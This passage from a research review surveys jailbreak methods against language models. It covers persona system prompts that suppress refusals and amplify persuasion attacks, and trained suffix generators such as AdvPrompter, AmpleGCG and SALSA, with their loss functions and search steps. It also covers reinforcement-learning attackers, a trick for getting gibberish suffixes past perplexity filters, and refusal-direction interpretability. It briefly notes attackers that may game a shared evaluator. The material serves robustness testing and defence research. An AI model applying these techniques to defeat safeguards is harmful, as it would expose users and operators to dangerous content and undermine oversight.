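Zhang and colleagues ran the search once on GPT-4o-mini and once on GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from 2024, and kept the persona with the lowest refusal rate from each run. They tested these personas on the 520 AdvBench requests and on 1,200 prompts from TrustLLM, a benchmark whose prompts already contain jailbreaks. The search had used none of these prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was harmful. Human checkers agreed with 49 of 50 sampled "harmful" verdicts and 46 of 50 sampled "not harmful" ones.

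| Target model and requests | Refusal rate without persona | Refusal rate with persona | ASR without persona | ASR with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 22.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o, TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 33.5% |

Refusals almost disappeared, but harmful answers on AdvBench hardly increased because the models declined in other ways. When asked for help with identity theft, for example, one playful persona joked that this was a bad idea and changed the subject to passwords and account security. The classifier did not count this response as a refusal, and the judge did not count it as harmful.

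The search selected personas by refusal rate, which in effect favoured a comic style over villainous characters. Among the 35 personas in the GPT-4o-mini population, the number with instructions to use short sentences rose from 1 to 29 over the 40 generations. The number with self-deprecating humour rose from 3 to 23, and the number with rhetorical questions rose from 3 to 21.

### The persona as an amplifier

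The same personas had a much larger effect when combined with another attack. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench for plain requests and for three existing attacks: a fixed template from the GPTFuzzer project, a translation into Arabic written in Latin letters, and PAP, which gives the request a respectable purpose such as research on public safety.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no persona | GPT-4o-mini, with persona | GPT-4o, no persona | GPT-4o, with persona |
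|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| GPTFuzzer template | 10.2% | 25.4% | 10.4% | 14.8% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 42.5% | 68.1% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 48.1% | 68.1% | 54.6% | 71.2% |

On GPT-4o-mini, the persona added 0.2 percentage points to the ASR of plain requests and 20 points to that of the persuasion attack, so it is better described as an amplifier than as an attack in itself. To give a harmful answer, the model must not refuse, and it must supply the content instead of changing the subject. The persona suppresses refusals but contains no argument for supplying the content, so the model answers a plain request with a joke. The persuasion attack contains such an argument, but 59.8% of the responses to it still contained a refusal, compared with 0.8% when the persona was added. Zhang and colleagues also hypothesize that the persona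 weakens the refusal mechanism and leaves the model more open to other attacks.

They also repeated the search on GPT-4o-mini, selecting for ASR instead of refusal rate. The winning persona was a witty, power-hungry manipulator. On TrustLLM, it reached an ASR of 45.1% without any other attack, compared with 28.8% for the comedian. But it did not strengthen the persuasion attack, which scored 44.1% alone, 43.7% with the manipulator and 53.3% with the comedian. A persona can therefore work as an attack by itself if the search selects for harmful answers. The amplifying effect seems limited to personas selected for low refusal rates, but this comparison rests on only one winner from each search.

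The amplification looks weaker when measured by the harm in each response, which GPT-4o-mini also graded from 1 to 5. Adding the persona to the persuasion attack on AdvBench raised the average grade from 3.10 to 3.13 on GPT-4o-mini and lowered it from 3.30 to 3.14 on GPT-4o. More responses contained something harmful, but the average response was about as harmful as before, perhaps because short, joking answers leave less room for detail. For the Arabic attack on GPT-4o, however, the average grade rose from 1.73 to 2.22 along with the ASR.

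The personas also worked on models the search had never queried. The first three rows below use the persona found on GPT-4o-mini, and the last uses the one found on GPT-4o. All figures are for AdvBench.

| New target model | Refusal rate, plain request | Same, with persona | ASR, persuasion attack | Same, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 1.5% | 54.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 24.6% | 59.8% | 80.4% |
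| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 63.6% |

With the persona, Llama 3.1 8B still refused 87.5% of plain requests, and the ASR on those requests was only 5.6%. The persona would therefore have seemed ineffective if tested alone, but it raised the ASR of the persuasion attack by 31 points, the largest gain in the table.

Zhang and colleagues tested three prompt-based defences. Telling the model in the system prompt that the assistant will not easily adopt a bad persona raised the refusal rate on AdvBench to 48.5% on GPT-4o, but only to 5.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Rewording the persona raised it to 26.7% and 30.2% respectively, and a template that puts safety first raised it to 16.2% and 18.5%. All of these rates are far below the roughly 99% measured without a persona. With these personas, however, a low refusal rate can occur alongside a low ASR,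 so the results do not show how many harmful answers the defences prevented. They also do not show whether the defences help when the persona is combined with another attack.

The attacker's access also matters, because the personas worked best in the system prompt, which developers can write through the model's API but ordinary chatbot users usually can't. The best of the 35 starting personas cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on AdvBench to 47.5% when placed in the system prompt. The lowest refusal rate was 62.7% with personas at the start of the user's message and 84.8% with them at the end.

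### Ordinary personas

Most system prompts that contain a persona have nothing to do with jailbreaks; a company may want its chatbot to be a cheerful tutor or a meticulous analyst. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such personas change the success of attacks prepared without them. They ran three attacks on seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 50 AdvBench requests. The attacks were PAIR; LAA, which optimises a suffix using token probabilities; and AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to improve hand-written jailbreaks. They then sent the same attack prompts under five system prompts, each describing one of the Big Five personality traits.

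Without an attack, no persona led to a harmful answer. With an attack, at least one persona raised the ASR in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The largest increase was for LAA on Llama 2 7B, from 2% with the default setup to 58% with a conscientious persona. On the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, the ASR rose from 1.5% to 53.9%. The conscientious persona is organised, dutiful and cautious, which makes it very different from DAN.

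No trait consistently made models safer or more vulnerable. The conscientious persona left AutoDAN's ASR on the same model unchanged at 16%. On Llama 3.1 8B, an agreeable persona cut AutoDAN's ASR from 54% to 2%. Results also depended on the requests. On two other request sets, LAA never succeeded against Llama 2 7B, with or without a persona.

Job descriptions from a public collection of prompts had similar effects. Park and colleagues sampled 15 and measured LAA's ASR with each. On Llama 2 13B, the default ASR was 14%, and with the roles it ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 roles raised the ASR from its default of 2% to between 10% and 86%.

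The meaning of a persona seems to matter more than its wording, at least for one model and attack. Ten paraphrases of each Big Five prompt left the traits in the same order of vulnerability on Llama 2 13B, with openness the most vulnerable and agreeableness the least. Wording still affected the attack success rate. The original agreeable persona looked protective, with a rate of 6% against the default of 14%, but its paraphrases averaged 18%.

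These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in the strongest current models. Park and colleagues also had the models always choose the most probable token. For LAA on Llama 2 7B, the differences between personas shrank when tokens were chosen more randomly, and the default ASR rose from 2% to 20%.

Even so, a test with a single system prompt covers only one of the conditions in which people use a model. An operator with a fixed system prompt needs the ASR measured with that prompt. An attacker who can write the system prompt will choose the persona that works best, so for that case the ASR to report for LAA on Llama 2 7B is at least 86%, not 2%.

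## Trained attack generators: how they learn and how well they work

The automated role-play methods above use language models to write and revise prompts without changing the models' weights. The main attraction of a trained attack generator is amortisation, which means doing a large computation once and reusing the result many times. At the speeds Paulus and colleagues measured, training their generator, AdvPrompter, takes about as long as 50 GCG searches, and generating each suffix after that takes almost no time.

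### How AdvPrompter learns

AdvPrompter starts out as the base version of Llama 2 7B, without chat training. It reads a harmful request x and writes a suffix q, and the target model receives the two together. Each training request also comes with a desired response y that opens by agreeing to the task. A good suffix makes y probable and reads like ordinary text, so the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) has two terms:

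L(x, q, y) = −Σ (1/t) · log p_target(y_t | x, q, y_<t) − λ · Σ log p_base(q_t | x, q_<t)

The first sum runs over the tokens of y and is small when the target model is likely to produce them. The factor 1/t gives earlier tokens more weight, so the tenth counts a tenth as much as the first, because the opening words largely decide whether the rest complies. The second sum runs over the tokens of the suffix and measures how improbable they are under an unmodified copy of Llama 2. It equals the suffix's length times the logarithm of its perplexity. The constant λ sets how much readability counts.

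Gradient descent on AdvPrompter's weights cannot easily reduce this loss, since a suffix consists of whole tokens that cannot change by small amounts. Paulus and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps:

1. **Search.** The search builds a suffix for each request one token at a time, up to 30 tokens. It keeps four partial suffixes in play. AdvPrompter suggests 48 next tokens for each, and the search carries forward four of the resulting 192 extensions, favouring those with the lowest loss.
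2. **Fine-tuning.** Training adjusts AdvPrompter's weights to make the suffixes from the search more probable. A buffer of 256 examples gives priority to suffixes that jailbroke the target and had a low loss.

Better weights lead to better suggestions, which lead to better suffixes to train on. Training makes ten passes through 312 AdvBench requests.

Grey-box access is enough for training because the search only has to rank candidates, and it can do that with the probability that the target assigns to y. AdvPrompter's own predictions take over the job that gradients do in GCG. An earlier gradient-based method for readable suffixes tests 512 candidates at a time where AdvPrompter tests 48. (That method is called AutoDAN, like the genetic algorithm in the previous section, but the two are different.)

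### AdvPrompter's results

The table gives ASR@10 and ASR@1 on 104 requests that AdvPrompter had not seen in training. The GCG figures are for suffixes optimised on the training requests and reused on the new ones, because this version of GCG, like AdvPrompter, needs no fresh search for each request.

| Target model | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | GCG, shared suffix | Perplexity, AdvPrompter | Perplexity, GCG |
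|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5 / 33.4 | 85.6 / 35.6 | 82.7 / 36.7 | 12 | 91,473 |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5 / 19.5 | 74.7 / 23.1 | 81.2 / 29.4 | 16 | 104,750 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1 / 54.3 | 95.9 / 58.7 | 99.0 / 46.2 | 42 | 114,190 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.7 / 1.0 | 46.1 / 12.5 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 87 | 106,375 |

Without the warm start, AdvPrompter and GCG succeed about equally often, but their perplexities differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so AdvPrompter's advantage is mostly that its prompts get past filters. GCG is much stronger when it runs a separate search for each request. On Vicuna-7B, this broke 99.1% of the training requests with one suffix each, so amortisation makes attacks faster but weaker per attempt.

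For the warm start, Paulus and colleagues first fine-tuned AdvPrompter on suffixes that their search had found against Vicuna-13B, then trained it against the target as before. This raised the ASR@10 on Llama 2 7B from 7.7% to 46.1%. The target model was the same, so the lower figure mostly reflected poor training of the attacker. A low ASR from any trained generator could have the same cause. The stronger attack was also less readable, with a perplexity of 159, so a strict filter might catch more of its suffixes.

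These rates come from checking responses against a list of refusal phrases. A stricter grader based on GPT-4 lowered the Vicuna-7B result from 87.5/33.4 to 72.8/22.7. It also reversed the single-attempt comparison on Mistral-7B, where AdvPrompter beat GCG under the phrase list (54.3% against 46.2%) but lost under the grader (35.1% against 41.4%).

### Why ten attempts achieve less than the formula predicts

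If every attempt on Vicuna-7B had an independent 33.4% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.334)^10 = 98.3%

The measured ASR@10 was 87.5%. The formula fails because requests differ in difficulty, as they do in Biroli's model. Suppose that AdvPrompter never succeeds on 12% of requests and succeeds 38% of the time on the rest. The ASR@1 would be 33.4%, but the ASR@10 would be only 87.3%, because ten attempts would succeed on nearly all of the second group and none of the first. This simple split is enough to account for the gap, though the real spread of difficulty is surely more complicated.

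A generator that keeps writing similar suffixes widens the spread. In these tests the target always chose its most probable next token, so the same request and suffix always produced the same response. If AdvPrompter wrote the same suffix every time for a given request, all ten attempts would succeed or all would fail. Paulus and colleagues saw this when they lowered the randomness of AdvPrompter's sampling and its performance fell to that of a single deterministic suffix.

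The gap was even larger for the warm-started version on Llama 2 7B. An ASR@1 of 12.5% would give 74% after ten independent attempts, but the measured rate was 46.1%.

### Learning from suffixes that already worked

AdvPrompter generates its own examples during training, while *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) takes its training examples from GCG. A GCG run returns only the suffix with the lowest loss. When Liao and Sun tried all the candidates from the search on 30 requests, the ASR on Llama 2 7B rose from 20% to 77%, with about 12,000 different working suffixes for each request on which the attack succeeded. Some low-loss suffixes failed because they made most of the desired response probable but not its first word, so the model opened with an apology and then refused. AdvPrompter's 1/t weights are meant to address the same problem.

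Liao and Sun kept the suffixes that worked for 318 AdvBench requests and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write such suffixes when given a request. The resulting generator, AmpleGCG, learns from suffixes that have already worked and gets no feedback on the new ones it writes. On 100 other requests, its attack success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was 83% with 50 samples per request and 99% with 200.

Most of AmpleGCG's advantage over a single shared GCG suffix comes from making more attempts. The single suffix succeeded on 39% of requests, while trying 257 shared suffixes saved from the same kind of run succeeded on 94%, and trying 257 AmpleGCG samples succeeded on 99%. The generator's advantage was clearer on the 56 test requests where every candidate from a separate GCG search had failed. AmpleGCG succeeded on 96% of these with 100 samples, compared with 80% for the 257 shared suffixes.

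Liao and Sun got AmpleGCG's suffixes past a perplexity filter by repeating the harmful request several times before the suffix. The suffixes are gibberish, like the ones AmpleGCG learned from, so the filter should otherwise stop them. The repetition diluted the gibberish and lowered the perplexity of the whole prompt. With 100 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests despite the filter, compared with none for GCG.

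*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) generates suffixes without using the request. Its generator is a variational autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress each example into a set of numbers and rebuild it. The network was trained on 1,686 published GCG suffixes, which had been optimised against three open models. To attack, SALSA decodes random numbers into a new suffix of up to 20 tokens. With 100 samples per request, it succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama 2 13B, which was not one of those three models.

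| Suffixes per request | 1 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of SALSA on Llama 2 13B | 5% | 48% | 73% | 84% | 96% |
| Independent attempts at 5% each | 5% | 54% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

The formula for independent attempts gives a close estimate here, which suggests that SALSA's chance of success is fairly similar across requests. The 5% is a rough estimate because it comes from one attempt at each of 100 requests. If a defence report allowed SALSA only one attempt per request, Llama 2 13B would look nearly immune to it.

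Rajput and Subramanyam also give a theoretical reason why imitation should work. The average success rate of the generator's suffixes differs from that of the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This bound is correct but gives no guarantee in practice, because the training distribution contains only the 1,686 collected suffixes. A generator that writes only new suffixes is at distance 1 from it, and the bound then allows any success rate.

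*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) produces readable suffixes and, like AdvPrompter, alternates between search and fine-tuning, but it needs only the target's text output. Its generator first learns from generic suffixes that an uncensored model wrote for AdvBench requests, then writes a pool of candidates for each request. Another language model scores the target's response to each candidate tried, from 0 to 2 on 21 criteria of harm, and a statistical model uses these scores to predict which candidates are worth trying next. Fine-tuning then makes the generator favour high-scoring suffixes. Basani and Zhang criticise AdvPrompter for searching token by token, which is slow, and for not adapting to the target. The second criticism seems to conflict with AdvPrompter's training, which scores every candidate on the target.

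### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes a complete prompt, the target model responds, and a judge gives the response a score, called the reward. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that earned a high reward. The attacker needs no examples of successful jailbreaks, and the target can be a black box.

Paulus and colleagues tried this in 2024 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm for training chatbots on human preferences. PPO found a working suffix when they trained on a single request, but training on the full set did not improve the ASR. They attributed this to the large number of choices (about 32,000 possible tokens at every step) and to how rarely attacks succeeded. The rarity of success is only a partly convincing explanation, because their reward was based on the graded loss, which changes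 even when an attack fails.

Most later attackers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several prompts for the same request. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, each prompt receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training raises the probability of prompts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If one of four prompts succeeds and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful prompt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 1%, every prompt would fail in 92% of groups of eight, so training needs either a reward that scores better failures above worse ones or an attacker that starts with a reasonable success rate.

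In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used graded rewards to train attackers with 7 to 14 billion parameters against GPT-4.1, which also served as the judge. One score, from 0 to 1, measures whether the response is on topic, harmful and detailed. Another measures whether the attacker's prompt is coherent and sticks to the request and the assigned strategy. The training scales each score separately within its group before adding them, so that a score with little variation still has some influence. In multi-turn conversations, the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message and receives a separate reward for each turn.

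The attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to do so. To prevent this, the team gave a score of zero to prompts that showed signs of it, such as code blocks or numbered lists. They also tried models whose refusals other researchers had removed, but these models' willingness to write jailbreaks did not automatically make them good at it.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) aimed to train an attacker that could pursue goals it had not seen in training. They took goals from garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses. For each goal, a large model generated specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging responses. These went into 36,220 training prompts for the attacker, Qwen3-8B. The reward was 1 for a successful attack,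 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output that contained no readable attack.

| Goals | Untrained Qwen3-8B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 33.89% | 85% |
| New | 20.87% | 29.35% |

Before training, the model already succeeded on a third of the familiar goals, so even a simple reward gave it something to learn from. This head start probably came from its detailed instructions. AdvPrompter's PPO version used a base model without such instructions and had no such head start. The first generator's learned attacks included role-play, so it overlaps with the previous section.

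Training helped much less on new goals, although another version, trained against Qwen3-8B as the target, reached 37.8%. The two rows are not strictly comparable because a language model judged the familiar goals using the generated rubrics, while garak's pattern-matching detectors judged the new ones. For some new goals, every attacker scored zero because the large model had changed the goal when it wrote the prompts. The fall from 85% to 29% therefore reflects both weak generalisation and measurement problems. However, success on some new goals peaked after the first of three passes through the training data, which points to real overfitting.

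In the largest known effort, OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a changing population of target models, using as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Most of these results concern prompt injection, in which text from a web page or file hijacks a model that is carrying out a task for someone else. They are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-Red would overcome a refusal, but they show that trained attackers are no longer limited to small models and old targets.

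### Training during the attack

All of these generators have fixed weights by the time they attack. *RED-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps training its generator while it works on a single request. It splits its attempts into rounds. After each round it scores the responses, updates a small set of added weights and writes the next batch of prompts with the updated model. It discards the added weights before the next request, so the attacker is fitted to one request and one target, but its training isn't reused for later requests.

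An attack on a request needs only one success, so Hu and colleagues changed the advantage to favour the best prompt in each round:

A_i = exp(βr_i) / Σ exp(βr_j) − 1/n

Here n is the number of prompts in the update, and β controls how strongly the best prompt dominates it. β rises from round to round. The table compares the two formulas for four prompts with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, using β = 2.

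| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Red-TTT advantage | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.61 |

GRPO reinforces the second-best prompt, while Red-TTT suppresses it and reinforces only the best one. Red-TTT also reuses the best prompts from earlier rounds in later updates.

Hu and colleagues tested three attackers, all built on Qwen2.5-7B, using 200 HarmBench requests against four target models: Llama 3 8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first attacker had no special training. The second used ReNeLLM, an existing procedure for rewriting requests. The third was Jailbreak-R1, which another team had trained with reinforcement learning. The figures are averages over the four targets.

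| Attacker | One attempt | 120 attempts, fixed weights | 120 attempts, Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| With ReNeLLM | 10.0% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |
| Average | 8.5% | 55.9% | 72.4% |

The middle column isolates the effect of ordinary training in advance. Reinforcement learning raised the same base model's score from 38.1% to 61.4% with the same number of attempts, but the difference was under five points with a single attempt. ReNeLLM scored even higher without any training, so a trained generator is not always the strongest attack.

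Red-TTT outperformed attackers with fixed weights in all 12 combinations of attacker and target, by 9 to 23 points. It also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests that the fixed attacker had failed on. Hu and colleagues tested how many attempts sampling alone needed to match Red-TTT in only one case, the untrained attacker against Llama 3 8B, and it took about 17 times as many.

The method is sensitive to its settings, however. In the same case, the full version scored 66.0% and sampling with fixed weights scored 49.0%. Replacing the new advantage with GRPO's lowered Red-TTT's score to 50.0%, and removing the stored prompts lowered it to 46.0%. Changing how the attempts were divided into rounds also removed most of the gain. A failed attempt to break a defence with this kind of training could easily result from a poor choice of settings.

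The HarmBench classifier contributes to both Red-TTT's reward and its reported ASR. *TRAP* (2026), another reinforcement learning attack, uses a single evaluator for both. An attacker trained this way may learn to score well without obtaining harmful content. Hu and colleagues rescored the untrained attacker's results with a separate judge, and Red-TTT kept its lead.

### Search without changing weights

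PAIR's attacker has fixed weights, so whatever it learns from a failed attempt exists only in the text of the conversation and is lost when the attack ends. The same is true of TAP, which explores several lines of revision as a tree. AutoDAN-Turbo saves strategies in a text library for later attacks, but the weights of the model that reads the library don't change.

A system can use reinforcement learning without being a trained attack generator. In *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a small network learns which of five edits to make next, such as shortening the prompt or combining it with another. GPT-3.5 Turbo then carries out the edit with fixed weights, so training improves the choice of edits but not the writing. Names in this area are also easy to confuse, and the paper wrongly describes AutoDAN-Turbo as a genetic algorithm, a description that fits the older AutoDAN.

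The evidence on whether revision beats plain repetition is mixed. In tests by Hu and colleagues, PAIR and TAP averaged success rates of about 14% and 15% with 120 attempts, far below the 55.9% for independent samples from the same attackers. Wallace and colleagues found the opposite with an internal OpenAI model, which succeeded more often when it was given the results of earlier attempts than when it made the same number of independent ones. OpenAI's test involved a different task, overriding a developer's instructions, but the attackers also differed greatly in ability. A 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak to make good use of the feedback. If so, a low ASR for PAIR could reflect the testers' choice of attacker model.

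### Transfer to other targets

A generator that works only on the model it was trained against is of limited use against a closed service. Liao and Sun trained a version of AmpleGCG on suffixes from four open models and tested it on 50 requests to OpenAI's models. With 400 sampled suffixes per request, it succeeded on 98% of the requests against one version of GPT-3.5 and 80% against an older version, but only 12% against GPT-4.

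Rajput and Subramanyam compared attack generators on GPT-4o, using 100 suffixes per request. AmpleGCG-Plus, a later version of AmpleGCG, scored 1% when trained on suffixes from Llama 2 13B alone and 22% when suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco models were added. SALSA scored 45%. A tester who had tried only the generator that scored 1% would have greatly overestimated GPT-4o's robustness. Rajput and Subramanyam attribute SALSA's result to training on three families of models, although about three quarters of its suffixes came from one of them.

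The choice of target model during training also matters for reinforcement learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers transferred better when trained against a relatively strong model, so they used GPT-4.1. Their attackers also generalised well to smaller open models that were not used in training. Paulus and colleagues found that AdvPrompter trained against Vicuna-13B did better than GCG on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even with one attempt per request. Llama 2 was again the hardest target.

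Given these results, there is little reason to leave a ready-made generator out of a defence test, since it can be a useful attack on a model it was not trained against. But a defence that withstands it may still fail against a generator trained to attack that defence.

### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning usually trains an attacker to maximise its average reward, which it does best by writing the single most rewarding prompt every time. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes an alternative in which the attacker aims to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, an attacker that maximises reward would always choose the first, while the alternative would choose them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time.

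*Active Attacks* (2025) found that a proportional attacker and a PPO attacker with a novelty bonus both wrote prompts that varied in wording but ended up in one category of harm. The paper's own method, which moves the attacker from easy targets to harder ones during training, found attacks in 6 of 11 categories.

GRPO has the same weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks became less varied over training, and two recently proposed remedies did not solve the problem. Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful attacks from their trained models were slightly less varied than those from the untrained model. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it also made training unstable and ruined some runs. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their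 success rate.

This loss of variety matters for robustness claims because a generator that has settled on one style tests the defence against little else. A filter that recognises that style, or fine-tuning that teaches the target to refuse the generator's output, could cut the ASR to near zero while other weaknesses remain. Low variety also limits the benefit of repeated attempts, as in the AdvPrompter example.

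### What an attack costs

Published times usually cover only writing the attack. AmpleGCG produces 200 suffixes for a request in about four seconds, but its training data came from GCG searches. Liao and Sun report that these searches took 122 hours for 100 requests to Llama 2 7B. At that rate, the 445 requests they began with would have taken about 540 hours on one GPU, not counting the searches on a second model. SALSA avoided these searches by using a collection that other researchers had published. It writes 100 suffixes in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus.

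That difference hardly matters to an attacker, who still has to send all 100 prompts to the target and check the responses. A commercial service charges for those queries, limits their rate and may detect a hundred versions of the same harmful request. AdvPrompter's ten attempts are easier to hide than SALSA's hundred, even though AdvPrompter takes longer to write each suffix. Researchers testing their own defence don't face these limits. They mainly need to train or obtain a generator strong enough that its failure is evidence that the defence works.

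## Measurements inside models: what role-play changes

Success rates measure how often an attack works, not what it changes inside the model. If role-play and adversarial suffixes disable refusals in the same way, a defence that works against one will probably work against the other. Researchers have begun to test this by recording and editing the internal states of open models.

### The refusal direction

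A language model represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), which passes through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward module processes each token separately, and the model adds the results to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is called a state.

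A direction is a list of numbers the same length as the model's state. Researchers can measure how strongly a state points along a direction, and can add the direction to the state or remove it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction by subtracting the average state on harmless requests from the average state on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse.

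Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, measured the effect of removing the refusal direction from several kinds of model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests rose from 2.5% to about 51%. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens without attention, it rose from 10.5% to 41.5%, while removing a random direction gave an ASR of 9%. Later studies found that refusal involves several directions, so the original is best understood as the dominant one in a larger set.

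Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction and redirect the attention heads that contribute to it. The harmful request is still in the prompt, but the signal that would normally lead to a refusal is weaker.

### Where role-play weakens the signal

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) asked whether role-play does something similar. They paired harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench with benign ones that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format but no harmful goal. They placed both versions in four role-play wrappers: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a red-team exercise and a historical case study. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

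The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests without a wrapper and 0% to 10.4% with one, depending on the model and benchmark. For the Llama and Qwen models, part of this drop may be due to a short system message that only the plain prompts included. Gemma's refusals fell just as clearly, although it had no system message in either case.

To see what had changed internally, Chowdhury and colleagues compared states at two places in the prompt. One was the request itself. The other was the handful of formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's answer, which are the last thing the model reads before it writes. At each place, let r be the average state for harmful requests minus the average for their benign partners, without a wrapper. Let δ be the same difference with the wrapper. The score is

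ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the wrapped prompts keep the full harmful–benign difference along its original direction, and 0 means nothing remains along it. For example, if r is (4, 0) and δ is (1, 2), the score is 4/16, or 0.25. A low score can therefore mean that the difference has shrunk, changed direction, or both. The paper calls the score "harmfulness retention" when it is measured at the request and "refusal transfer" when it is measured at the start of the answer.

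The table gives the scores for AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It separates requests that the model stopped refusing once they were wrapped from those it still refused.

| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Start of answer, refusal lost | Start of answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
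| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Role-play leaves most of the internal difference between harmful and benign requests intact at the request, but little of it remains where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. In Llama, the difference at the start of the answer shrank to 29% of its original size, and its direction changed. The same pattern appeared on HarmBench.

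The score at the request is about the same whether or not the model refused, so it is little help in predicting which attacks will succeed. The score at the start of the answer differs between refusals and non-refusals. Some of these groups are very small (under the academic wrapper, Llama kept its refusal on only 4 AdvBench requests), but the gap remained when the researchers excluded small groups and used a common reference for r. Qwen3 has no scores for kept refusals because it refused none of the wrapped requests.

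The two places differ partly because these models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the request cannot alter the states at the request. The finding is still useful because it shows that the model need not mistake a harmful request for a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, had already found that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing the model's internal judgement of harm.

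The pattern also appeared with automatically written prompts modelled on GUARD. These prompts succeeded on 46% to 62% of the 50 requests tried on each model. When they succeeded, the scores fell from 0.88–0.94 at the request to 0.05–0.09 at the start of the answer.

### How the parts of a wrapper combine

Chowdhury and colleagues also split each wrapper into three parts. The persona is the role and assignment before the request, the scenario is the framing around it, and the closing instructions are the task, rules and output format after it. The paper calls the closing instructions the "suffix", but they are ordinary instructions, not an adversarial suffix. The researchers tested all eight combinations of these parts on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, with the same system-message policy throughout. The figures are averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and the four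 wrappers.

| Parts included | Harmful answers | Refusals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
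| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

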